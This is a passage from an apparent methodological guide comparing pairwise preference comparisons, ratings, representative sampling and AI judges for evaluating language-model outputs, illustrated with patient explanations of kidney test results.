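
The developer could do the same with explanations that patients have already rated. Suppose one explanation has an average rating of 2 and a Bradley–Terry score of −1.1, and another has an average rating of 4 and a score of 1.1. Then a = 1 and b = 0 fit both. If version A's score is 0.4 and version B's is 0, the formula gives A a rating of about 3.4 and B a rating of 3.0.

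As a check, Zhao, Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' ratings differed by 0.16 points on average when they used the same anchors, compared with 0.28 without anchors, so the choice of scoring method matters little with anchors. This doesn't show that the anchors are right, because any error in them would affect both methods.

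I'm more worried about how the anchors were chosen. Picking items that people agree about leaves out the ones that divide them, and those are the texts whose win rates and average ratings can disagree. A developer who uses anchors should hold out some rated explanations, including controversial ones, and check whether the formula predicts their ratings.

### Evidence from texts

Studies of text also tend to find comparisons more consistent. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) summarises 2017 work by Carlson and Montgomery, in which online workers compared texts such as political adverts. Scores from those comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings, but the two methods differed in who answered as well as in what they were asked. The scores also required many comparisons, with each of 935 adverts appearing in about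 20 pairs and each of 334 written survey answers in about 38. The workers judged properties of the texts, such as which advert was more negative. Judging clarity is probably closer to this than to saying which text one likes more.

In a related method, best–worst scaling, a person sees four items and picks the best and the worst. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested the method in 2017 by having people judge how positive or negative words and phrases are. It gave more consistent results than a rating scale with the same number of annotations.

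Machine translation, by contrast, moved from comparisons to ratings. The field's main annual evaluation used to rank systems by having people order several translations of a sentence. In 2017 it switched to rating single translations on a 0-to-100 scale, which shows how good a translation is as well as which is better. The matter is still unsettled, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which annotators agreed more when they judged two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

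The developer can't learn from these studies how often a patient's choice would contradict that patient's own ratings. Together with the paintings, the studies support the narrower conclusion that comparisons usually order similar items more consistently. They don't establish that a survey would give the same order.

### Why the two formats can disagree

One reason is that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary (separate evaluation) offered more if it was the one that looked new. People who saw both (joint evaluation) offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that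 20,000 is more.

A patient may rate version A of an explanation as perfectly clear when reading it alone, then find it less clear after seeing that version B includes the normal range and version A doesn't. Neither judgement is wrong, but the hospital will send each patient only one explanation, so the separate rating is closer to what patients will experience.

The wording of the question can affect people's answers even when they see the same options. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that many people would choose a near-certain small win over a long shot at a larger one, yet put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. A common explanation is that people focus more on the amount of money when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. Preference reversal is a reason for some care with Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay labels,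 although their labellers at least saw both answers when they named an amount.

One example from Bansal and colleagues looks like this kind of effect. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, and neither answer followed it. Two of three people preferred the longer answer, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the other answer was "kind of boring". The people who rated the longer answer alone, with no other answer to compare it with, instead checked it against the instructions, found several violations, and gave it a 2. The shorter answer got a 4.

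Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw both answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings implied a different verdict from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as choices did. Seeing the answers together may therefore matter more than choosing between them. However, nobody collected the separate ratings twice. If a second round had disagreed with the first on 50% of pairs, most of the 58% would be noise.

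### Whether either answer is stable

Any comparison of formats needs that second round because it measures test–retest reliability, which is how closely a person's answers agree when they are asked the same question again. This reliability sets the standard for judging agreement between formats. Suppose patients repeat their own choice between A and B 80% of the time, and their two rounds of ratings also put A and B in the same order 80% of the time. If the errors are random, two formats that measure the same preference would still agree only 80% of the time. A later step in a validation study is to correct correlations for this unreliability.

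The painting experts were fairly consistent. Each saw 30 pairs a second time and gave the same answer as before for 78% to 93% of them, depending on the expert. They were judging the subject they knew best, so members of the public may well be less consistent.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions again much later, many gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call answers from people with no real opinion "non-attitudes". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the human judgements used to train chatbots contain many of them.

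Their first source is PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases where one person gave identical replies from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference to report | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
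| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the text or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares but has not made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

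The types are useful because they need different remedies. A developer might drop ratings of greetings, split "good" into narrower questions, or fix a confusing form. The counts are less useful because all 44 cases were picked for their differing scores, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also assigned the types by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. PRISM participants also often saw several chatbots' replies at once, so a greeting's score may have depended on the replies next to it.

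Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a broader set of 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, which have similar prompts and scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those pairs had identical replies. In the rest, the person may have thought one reply was better.

In PluriHarms, their second source, people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests were essentially the same but worded differently. In 70.8% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. The large gaps were concentrated in technical requests. For two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. Patients reading about kidney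 function may be similarly inconsistent in their ratings, because that material is also technical.

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of requests. I don't think we can conclude much from this figure. The paper counts people as inconsistent if their ratings vary a lot among requests on the same theme, relative to how much their ratings vary in general, rather than if they answer a repeated question differently. Someone who rates shoplifting tips 20 and armed-robbery plans 90 would look inconsistent on the theme of crime, although those ratings make sense.

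It is also unclear how the 18.6% relates to the simulation described in an appendix, which repeatedly drew five annotators per request. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some close verdicts will change whenever half the annotators are removed, so these counts need to be compared with the number that would change if half were removed at random, which isn't reported.

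Even under the more modest conclusion, the instability is in the survey data, because PRISM and PluriHarms both consist of ratings. When a win rate and an average rating disagree, the developer therefore can't assume the rating is more trustworthy.

### The order of the questions

Even people's yes-or-no answers about a single text can depend on how the task is laid out. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned people to five layouts and gave everyone the same definitions. People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language.

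Some of that gap may come from people saving effort, since on a single screen they can tick one box and move on. Order alone had a smaller effect. With the two questions on consecutive screens, people marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. An earlier study by Beck and colleagues, cited by Kern and colleagues, found a larger difference, 46.6% against 39.3%.

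Random assignment rules out differences between the people as the cause of these gaps, a control that Bansal and colleagues' study lacked. A gap of several points is as large as many of the differences developers report between models. If the patient survey asks "How helpful was this explanation?" before asking about clarity, the comparison form should also ask about helpfulness first. Otherwise the developer may mistake an effect of question order for an effect of comparing.

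### When to collect comparisons, ratings or both

Comparisons are the better choice when the developer only needs to know which of two similar versions patients prefer. They also require fewer patients when there are few versions. Suppose version A's true average rating is 0.2 points higher on the 5-point scale, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and A would win 60% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 200 patients if each compared both versions, or about 780 if each rated one. This advantage shrinks as versions are added, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of versions.

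Ratings are still needed for claims about absolute levels, and they work better than comparisons when people will only see one version. They are also quicker for sorting many texts into good, middling and poor. A scale with more steps may help if most texts score near the top.

Collecting both ratings and comparisons makes sense when the developer plans to use comparisons repeatedly in place of the survey. The simplest design is the split-ballot experiment described earlier, with the same question order in every group. If each patient has to do both tasks, the ratings should come first, with a break before the comparisons, as in the painting study. Patients shouldn't be asked to make their answers match. Collecting both may also help with training. Wang and colleagues' reward model trained on both kinds of data chose the better answer 93.7% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared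 with 93.0% for the best model trained on ratings alone and 92.7% for the best trained on comparisons alone. The gain is small, and RewardBench only measures how often a model picks the better answer, so it can't show whether the model's scores are at the right level.

The developer should ask some questions twice, whichever format it uses. For annotators who judge many texts, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Patients who answer only one question can't be checked this way, but the developer could ask a random subsample of them the same question again a week or two later. Repeating a question catches careless and unformed answers, but not a patient who takes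 "clear" to mean "short" and gives the same answer both times, so it is also worth asking a few patients what they thought the question meant.

If the ratings and comparisons produce different winners by more than chance and retest noise can explain, the choice between them should depend on how people will encounter the text. More data won't settle it. A hospital that sends each patient one explanation should use the ratings, while a company whose customers try two assistants side by side before buying one has better reason to use the comparisons.

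## Matching the people who compare to the people surveyed

Even a well-designed comparison gives the wrong result if the wrong people answer it. The developer wants to know what adult patients think, but most of the comparisons used to develop language models come from whoever was easiest to reach.

### Where comparisons come from

Many preference comparisons come from paid annotators, often a small group who each judge a large number of pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. Usually only one annotator judges each pair, so researchers can't tell from the data whether other people would have disagreed.

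This may be one reason why reward models do worse on matters of taste. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three annotators estimate how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at 0.57 when it had several.

Public leaderboards get their comparisons from visitors. People come to Chatbot Arena by choice, write their own prompts and vote as often as they like. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the published votes don't identify the voter. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people or from one. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026), the paper describing it, mentions optional questions about users' backgrounds only as a future possibility.

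A company can also ask the users of its own product, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This reaches the right population, but the people who click are mostly those with strong feelings. Suppose 1,000 patients read an explanation and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied patients and 10% of the others click a button, the company gets 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. That is an approval rate of 29%, even though 80% of the patients were satisfied. Showing users two answers and asking which is better has the same problem if only some of them reply.

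Finally, researchers can recruit a sample to match a population. How well this works depends on how they recruit.

### What a random sample adds

In a probability sample, the researcher selects participants at random from a sampling frame, and everyone on the frame has a known chance of selection. Even traits that nobody measured, such as patience with long texts, then match those of the frame apart from chance error, and the researcher can calculate the likely size of that error. Refusals weaken this guarantee because people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

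An opt-in panel is a list of people who have signed up for paid studies. Researchers can set quotas so that a sample from the panel matches the population on age, gender and a few other traits. The sample may still differ from the population in other ways, including in whatever made these people sign up.

PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies from the previous section, is an example of careful recruitment from a panel. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. For the UK and the US, they used samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Matched samples weren't available for other countries, so they ran 33 national studies, one for each country where Prolific had more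 than one eligible person. They set quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants and balanced the studies by gender where they could.

PRISM recruited participants born in 75 countries, but they are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the results can't be assumed to hold for the populations of those countries.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) unintentionally illustrate what quotas leave out in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They selected 145 PRISM participants to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion, and no category with a quota missed its target by more than 4.4 percentage points. But only 56 of the 145 came from the US part of the study, and 27 came from the UK part. Sana and colleagues acknowledge this as a compromise that gave them a larger pool to choose from.

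A newer dataset, Community Alignment, is larger than PRISM but covers fewer countries. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators on age, gender and ethnicity, but deliberately avoided calling it representative. They used that word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov also matched on education and region. Matching on more traits is an improvement, but it isn't random selection.

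### The HUMAINE study

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much it matters who answers. In its study, HUMAINE, 23,404 participants compared 28 models. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups in the US and UK, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and weighted the results to match the census.

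Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the UK, Mistral's Magistral Medium model ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could easily swap places. But the groups were roughly similar in size, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why age stands out. Participants also chose their own topics, which is a more serious complication. If older people asked about different things, they may have ranked the models differently because of the topics rather than their tastes. The developer can separate the effects of topic and taste by showing every age group explanations of the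 same test results.

All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to them. Prolific's business benefits from a finding that companies should pay attention to who their raters are. The data are public, so others can check the analysis, and the conflict of interest isn't a reason to dismiss the rank shifts. But the study had no probability sample to compare with, so although it shows that older and younger people on Prolific disagree, it doesn't show whether older people on Prolific resemble older people in general.

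### What so many ties mean

HUMAINE participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that an ordinary chat may not give people much to judge safety by. The second explanation seems likely to be at least partly right, since about 72% of the conversations were requests for information.

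The two tie rates also show that an overall preference is a poor substitute for a question about trust. Even if every overall tie was also a tie on trust, people picked an overall winner but saw no difference in trust in at least 55% of comparisons.

Comparing on trust directly has problems too. Suppose version A wins 20% of comparisons on trust, loses 15% and ties 65%. Its win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half and 57% if the developer leaves them out, so a report should give all three shares. A tie also doesn't show whether the patient trusted both versions or neither. Chatbot Arena provides this kind of information by letting voters mark both answers as bad, but the analysis in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes those votes, whereas a satisfaction survey would count that dissatisfaction.

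A developer who needs to know about trust should therefore ask for ratings, or at least use test results where trust matters, such as worrying ones.

### Reweighting the votes

If the mix of voters doesn't match the population but the developer knows who cast each vote, the developer can weight each group's result by its share of the population, which survey researchers call post-stratification. Suppose the votes on versions A and B look like this.

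| | Share of votes | Share of population | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Older users | 30% | 70% | 40% |

The raw win rate for A is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Weighting the same votes by the population shares gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, so A loses instead of winning.

The correction makes the result somewhat less precise, because each older user's vote now counts more than five times as much as each younger user's. With 1,000 votes, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 570 votes with the right mix of ages. Its margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the developer couldn't quite rule out a tie.

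The weights also have to describe the right population. HUMAINE uses national figures, but people who get kidney tests are older than adults in general, so the hospital's patient records would be a better source. If some people vote much more often than others, the developer should also average each person's votes before weighting, as Sana and colleagues do.

Their experiment gives some idea of how much weighting matters in training. They trained one model on all the PRISM preferences and another on the same preferences reweighted towards US demographics. An AI judge compared the models' answers using a list of principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. A third model, trained only on the preferences of the panel of 145, beat the unweighted one 62% of the time, but this result comes from a single randomly drawn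 panel, and a model trained on another panel might have done better or worse.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that the people who answered in each group resemble those who didn't. Suppose the older users in the example all came from an online panel, but half of older people are rarely online, and 60% of that half prefer the shorter version A. Older people are then split evenly, and the true share of the population who prefer A is 53%. The weighted figure of 46% is further from that than the raw 54%, which is close only by chance.

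The problem is worse when the decision to answer depends on the answer itself, as with thumbs-up buttons. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such feedback, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for users' true satisfaction. The raw approval rate was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Methods that grouped the conversations by topic and weighted each topic by its true frequency were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

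Morandi and Viswanathan seem too optimistic in suggesting that a company can get this information from its feedback channel. The 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down from earlier fit a text that satisfied 80% of patients, if dissatisfied patients were more likely to respond. They fit equally well a text that satisfied 29%, if all patients were equally likely to respond. The company could distinguish these cases by asking a random sample of patients, but not by counting clicks.

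Weighting also can't help a group with no members in the sample, and it does little for a tiny one. HUMAINE had only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, and a win rate based on 26 votes has a margin of error of about 19 points. The researchers therefore gave each model a baseline score plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged the adjustments using population shares as weights. This allows estimates for small groups to draw on data from larger ones, but it assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. When the researchers checked this assumption on tie rates, combinations of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, although some of that will be noise from the smallest groups.

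A panel may have almost no participants from some countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tested models adapted to five countries but could run their human evaluation in only three, because Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To try to get around this problem, they built their dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries, mostly face to face. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn the respondents' answers into about 500,000 comparisons. Each comparison has a question to a chatbot, a reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't.

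PLURAL therefore has a better sample than PRISM, but none of its respondents made any of the comparisons. The synthetic comparisons preserve much of the national pattern in the survey answers. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the synthetic comparisons, and 89% using the original answers. But nobody has tested whether the respondents would have chosen the replies attributed to them.

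The prompts also need to match the target population. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and people in the US asked more about abortion than people in any other region. The topic also changed which models did well. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If a leaderboard's visitors mostly ask about programming, giving the older visitors more weight produces a better estimate of what older people think of answers about programming, but it reveals very little about what they think of answers on other topics, such as kidney tests.

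Even the right people with the right prompts can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that four replies sampled from a model in the usual way included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four replies that represent diverse values, this rose to 60%. Similarly, if both of the developer's versions are plain text, votes between them can't show that most patients wanted a diagram.

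### One average ranking or several winners

Even when a developer has the right people and the right prompts, groups may still disagree. Developers usually resolve this with a single ranking based on the weighted average. There is a good case for this, since everyone counts equally and the result is easy to explain. A survey's headline figure is also an average, so a developer who wants to reproduce it has to average too.

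But a model can have a good average rating and still serve one group badly. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 US participants, used their average ratings to pick a model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to pick better models for the population as a whole than representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off.

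In the same dataset, no model was the favourite of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it alongside three others. A model can be the first choice of fewer than half the people in a field of four and still win every head-to-head contest, so this figure is less striking than it seems.

PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that 49% of them asked for truthfulness and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Some of those who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. People who leave a value out of a short answer don't necessarily oppose it, so the low percentages are weak evidence of conflict. The stronger evidence is that some people asked for human-like behaviour or strict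 safety limits and others explicitly rejected them.

One alternative to a single ranking is a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, explain how it works. For each pair of models, take i's share of wins minus its share of losses against j, and call this margin m(i, j). The lottery is a set of probabilities p(i) for which

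Σ p(i) × m(i, j) ≥ 0 for every rival j

where the sum runs over all the models. A model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In the earlier example of a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, each version gets one third.

The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they don't force contradictory preferences into a single score. Adding a copy of an existing model also leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, whereas it can change a Bradley–Terry ranking. But maximal lotteries, like Bradley–Terry rankings, use only win rates, so they don't reflect how strongly people feel.

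An ordinary maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities, because it starts from the pooled votes. In the example with younger and older users, B wins 54% of the weighted comparisons, so the lottery always picks B. If younger people made up 51% of the population instead of 30%, it would always pick A.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in the worst-served group. In the example, it would pick A and B equally often. The worst win rate in either group is then 45%, compared with 40% among younger users if everyone gets B. When the researchers divided Chatbot Arena votes by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models. This raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

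The drawback is that a small group can have as much influence as a large one. With full protection for every group, 26 people's votes could decide the outcome, even though those votes might be mostly noise. The groups also have to be meaningful. Khalaf and colleagues defined groups by prompt language because it was the only identifier in the Arena data, but prompt language doesn't indicate a voter's age.

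A weighted average estimates what the population thinks, while a lottery helps decide what to release. The developer could report the average alongside each age group's result and still release both versions. The hospital could then let patients choose between a short explanation and a long one instead of assigning them by lottery.

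## Using AI judges and text metrics in place of people

Finding the right patients is slow, so a developer may use a language model to compare versions A and B instead. An AI judge can process thousands of pairs overnight, and a text metric is even faster.

### Running an AI-judge comparison

The developer collects, say, 200 test results with both explanations of each, then writes the judge's prompt. It should stay as close to the survey question as a comparison allows, for example "Which explanation would an adult patient find clearer?", and it should define a tie. (Having the model answer the survey as if it were a patient is a different substitute, with its own problems.)

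Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how a language model labels text. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had earlier given to people to label. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed but varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it answered both questions together and, if so, in what order, and whether it stated its confidence. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same setup, 0.76 between different setups, and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and setup.

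Those results were for labels, and comparisons may be more or less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Either way, rerunning one prompt doesn't show how much the result depends on that wording. The developer should write three or four reasonable prompts in advance and report the win rate under each.

The judge then compares every pair in both orders. Suppose A wins in both orders for 90 of the 200 test results, B wins in both orders for 60, and the verdict flips for the other 50. If a flip counts as a tie, A's win rate is (90 + 25) / 200, or 57.5%. Leaving out the flips gives 90 / 150, or 60%. The developer should also report the 25% flip rate, since it shows how often the order decided the verdict.

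Some researchers keep more detail about each verdict. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) also asked the judge how much better the winner was, turned each verdict into a number and averaged the numbers from the two orders. A strong win for A in one order and a weak win for B in the other then leaves A slightly ahead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) combined the probabilities that the judge assigned to "A", "B" and "tie" in each order. This requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

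The win rate is enough to compare two versions, but for more than two the developer can fit a Bradley–Terry model, after first checking for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 10.8% of cases with the smaller of two Llama 3 judges and 7.6% with the larger. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a sorting procedure that ranks texts with far fewer comparisons than testing every pair. Cycles can make a sort go wrong, so the method keeps several candidate rankings wherever the judge's preference is uncertain.

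### Position, length, style and self-preference

Running both orders removes most of the effect of position bias on the win rate, because each version comes first equally often.

Length is harder to correct for. Yoon and colleagues studied how much helpfulness a model loses through safety training. Their judge compared a model's answers to harmless but suspicious-sounding questions with those from a copy with its refusal behaviour removed, and they used the copy's win rate to measure the loss. For Google's Gemma 3, this win rate was on average 19.3 points higher in five other languages than in English. When they kept only pairs where neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, the gap fell to 13.3 points. For Qwen2.5, it fell from 10.9 to 8.0 points.

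Roughly 30% of the gap was associated with length. Some of that association may have been legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Matching on length removes good reasons for preferring a long answer along with bad ones.

For style more generally, researchers add terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use a version that amounts to

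P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w·x)))

where x lists measured differences between the two answers, such as their length and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The weights w, which the analyst estimates together with the scores, capture how strongly each difference sways the judge. The scores then compare the models as if their answers had the same style.

This correction needs variety in the data. Version A is always three sentences and version B is always two paragraphs, so no analysis of their comparisons can separate a preference for B from a preference for length. The developer could write a third version that makes A as long as B without adding information. If the judge prefers this version to A and patients don't, the developer has measured the judge's length bias directly.

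Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Remeli and Hardt control for this with another term in x, and a developer can use a judge from a different company. If one model wrote both A and B, this bias shouldn't favour either.

In one experiment, Tripathi and colleagues instructed the judges to ignore length and order and to be as objective as possible, but the judges still favoured wordier answers. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also found that side-by-side comparison strengthens judges' preference for wordiness and an authoritative tone. They propose having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them.

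### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues' best-known result is that distracting features flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on scores. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. A language model then rewrote the losing answer in one of three ways, with instructions not to change its facts, numbers or mistakes.

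- The assertive rewrite sounded confident and authoritative.
- The prolix rewrite used dense sentences and technical vocabulary, as if one expert were addressing another.
- The sycophantic rewrite was exceptionally polite and accommodating.

The judge then evaluated the pair again. A flip meant that it now preferred the rewritten answer. The judges were four open models, two small and two large, and the average flip rates were almost the same for all three rewrites.

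The scores look more robust partly because they are coarse, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip. In a separate test with answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

Coarseness isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also paired answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions with answers that broke none. Comparisons and scores both usually identified the better answer. Rewriting the faulty answer to sound assertive made the comparisons much less accurate, particularly when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but left the scores about as accurate as before.

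The 35% is an imperfect measure of error. The results include no neutral rewrite, so rewriting of any kind might have caused some of the flips. A flip also isn't necessarily a mistake if the aim is to predict a survey, because people may like a confident tone too. The prolix rewrite is the most worrying for the developer, because patients would probably find its expert vocabulary less clear, yet it swayed the judges about as often as the other rewrites did.

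Having AI judges score each answer separately instead can produce unreliable rankings of systems, as Anand's results showed. These scores are also hard for developers to correct. Liu and colleagues adjusted AI judges' coherence scores so that high and low scores were as common as in human ratings. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of news summaries. The judges apparently applied different standards from people, which adjusting the overall distribution of scores cannot fix.

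### Rankings that match known accuracy

Remeli and Hardt offer the strongest recent evidence in favour of comparisons. They took five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and ranked between 10 and 27 models on each by accuracy. They then showed a judge pairs of answers without the answer key and asked which answer it was more confident was correct. Bradley–Terry scores from these choices gave a second ranking.

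With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, with 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the other benchmark, SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about a fifth of pairs were in the wrong order.

The paper's claim about weak judges needs a similar qualification, because comparisons can improve a weak judge's ranking but don't always. Remeli and Hardt measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, but its comparisons gave a tau of 0.56, against 0.24 when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Two other weak judges, phi-4 and Gemma 3, reached only 0.16 and 0.24 with comparisons, and Gemma 3 did better by marking answers directly.

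Correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in almost 58% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had little basis for choosing between them other than appearance.

Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model keeps repeating itself after giving its answer. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, adding echo to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, but it had no clear effect when only one answer was correct. Less accurate models tend to echo more, so a judge that penalised echo moved the ranking closer to one based on accuracy.

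### Why both results can be true

A ranking averages thousands of verdicts, which reduces the effect of random errors. Suppose A gives the better answer in 60% of pairs, and a judge gets 30% of verdicts wrong at random. A then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons, so its lead shrinks but it stays ahead.

Now suppose the judge always chooses B when B is better, but also chooses it in 30% of the cases where A is better. Its verdicts are wrong 18% of the time, and A wins 42% of comparisons when it should win 60%. This judge makes fewer mistakes but picks the wrong winner, because all its mistakes favour B.

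The two papers allow for different kinds of error. Remeli and Hardt left the models' styles unchanged, and at least one visible flaw went along with inaccuracy. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added attractive features to the losing answers, which broke any such link. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in the comparison-based ranking, while the score-based ranking changed less. Remeli and Hardt say they did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

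The developer's case is closer to the second situation. The length difference is always in the same direction, so more test results won't average it out. If both explanations are medically accurate, the judge can't use correctness to decide any of the comparisons, so it falls back on appearance.

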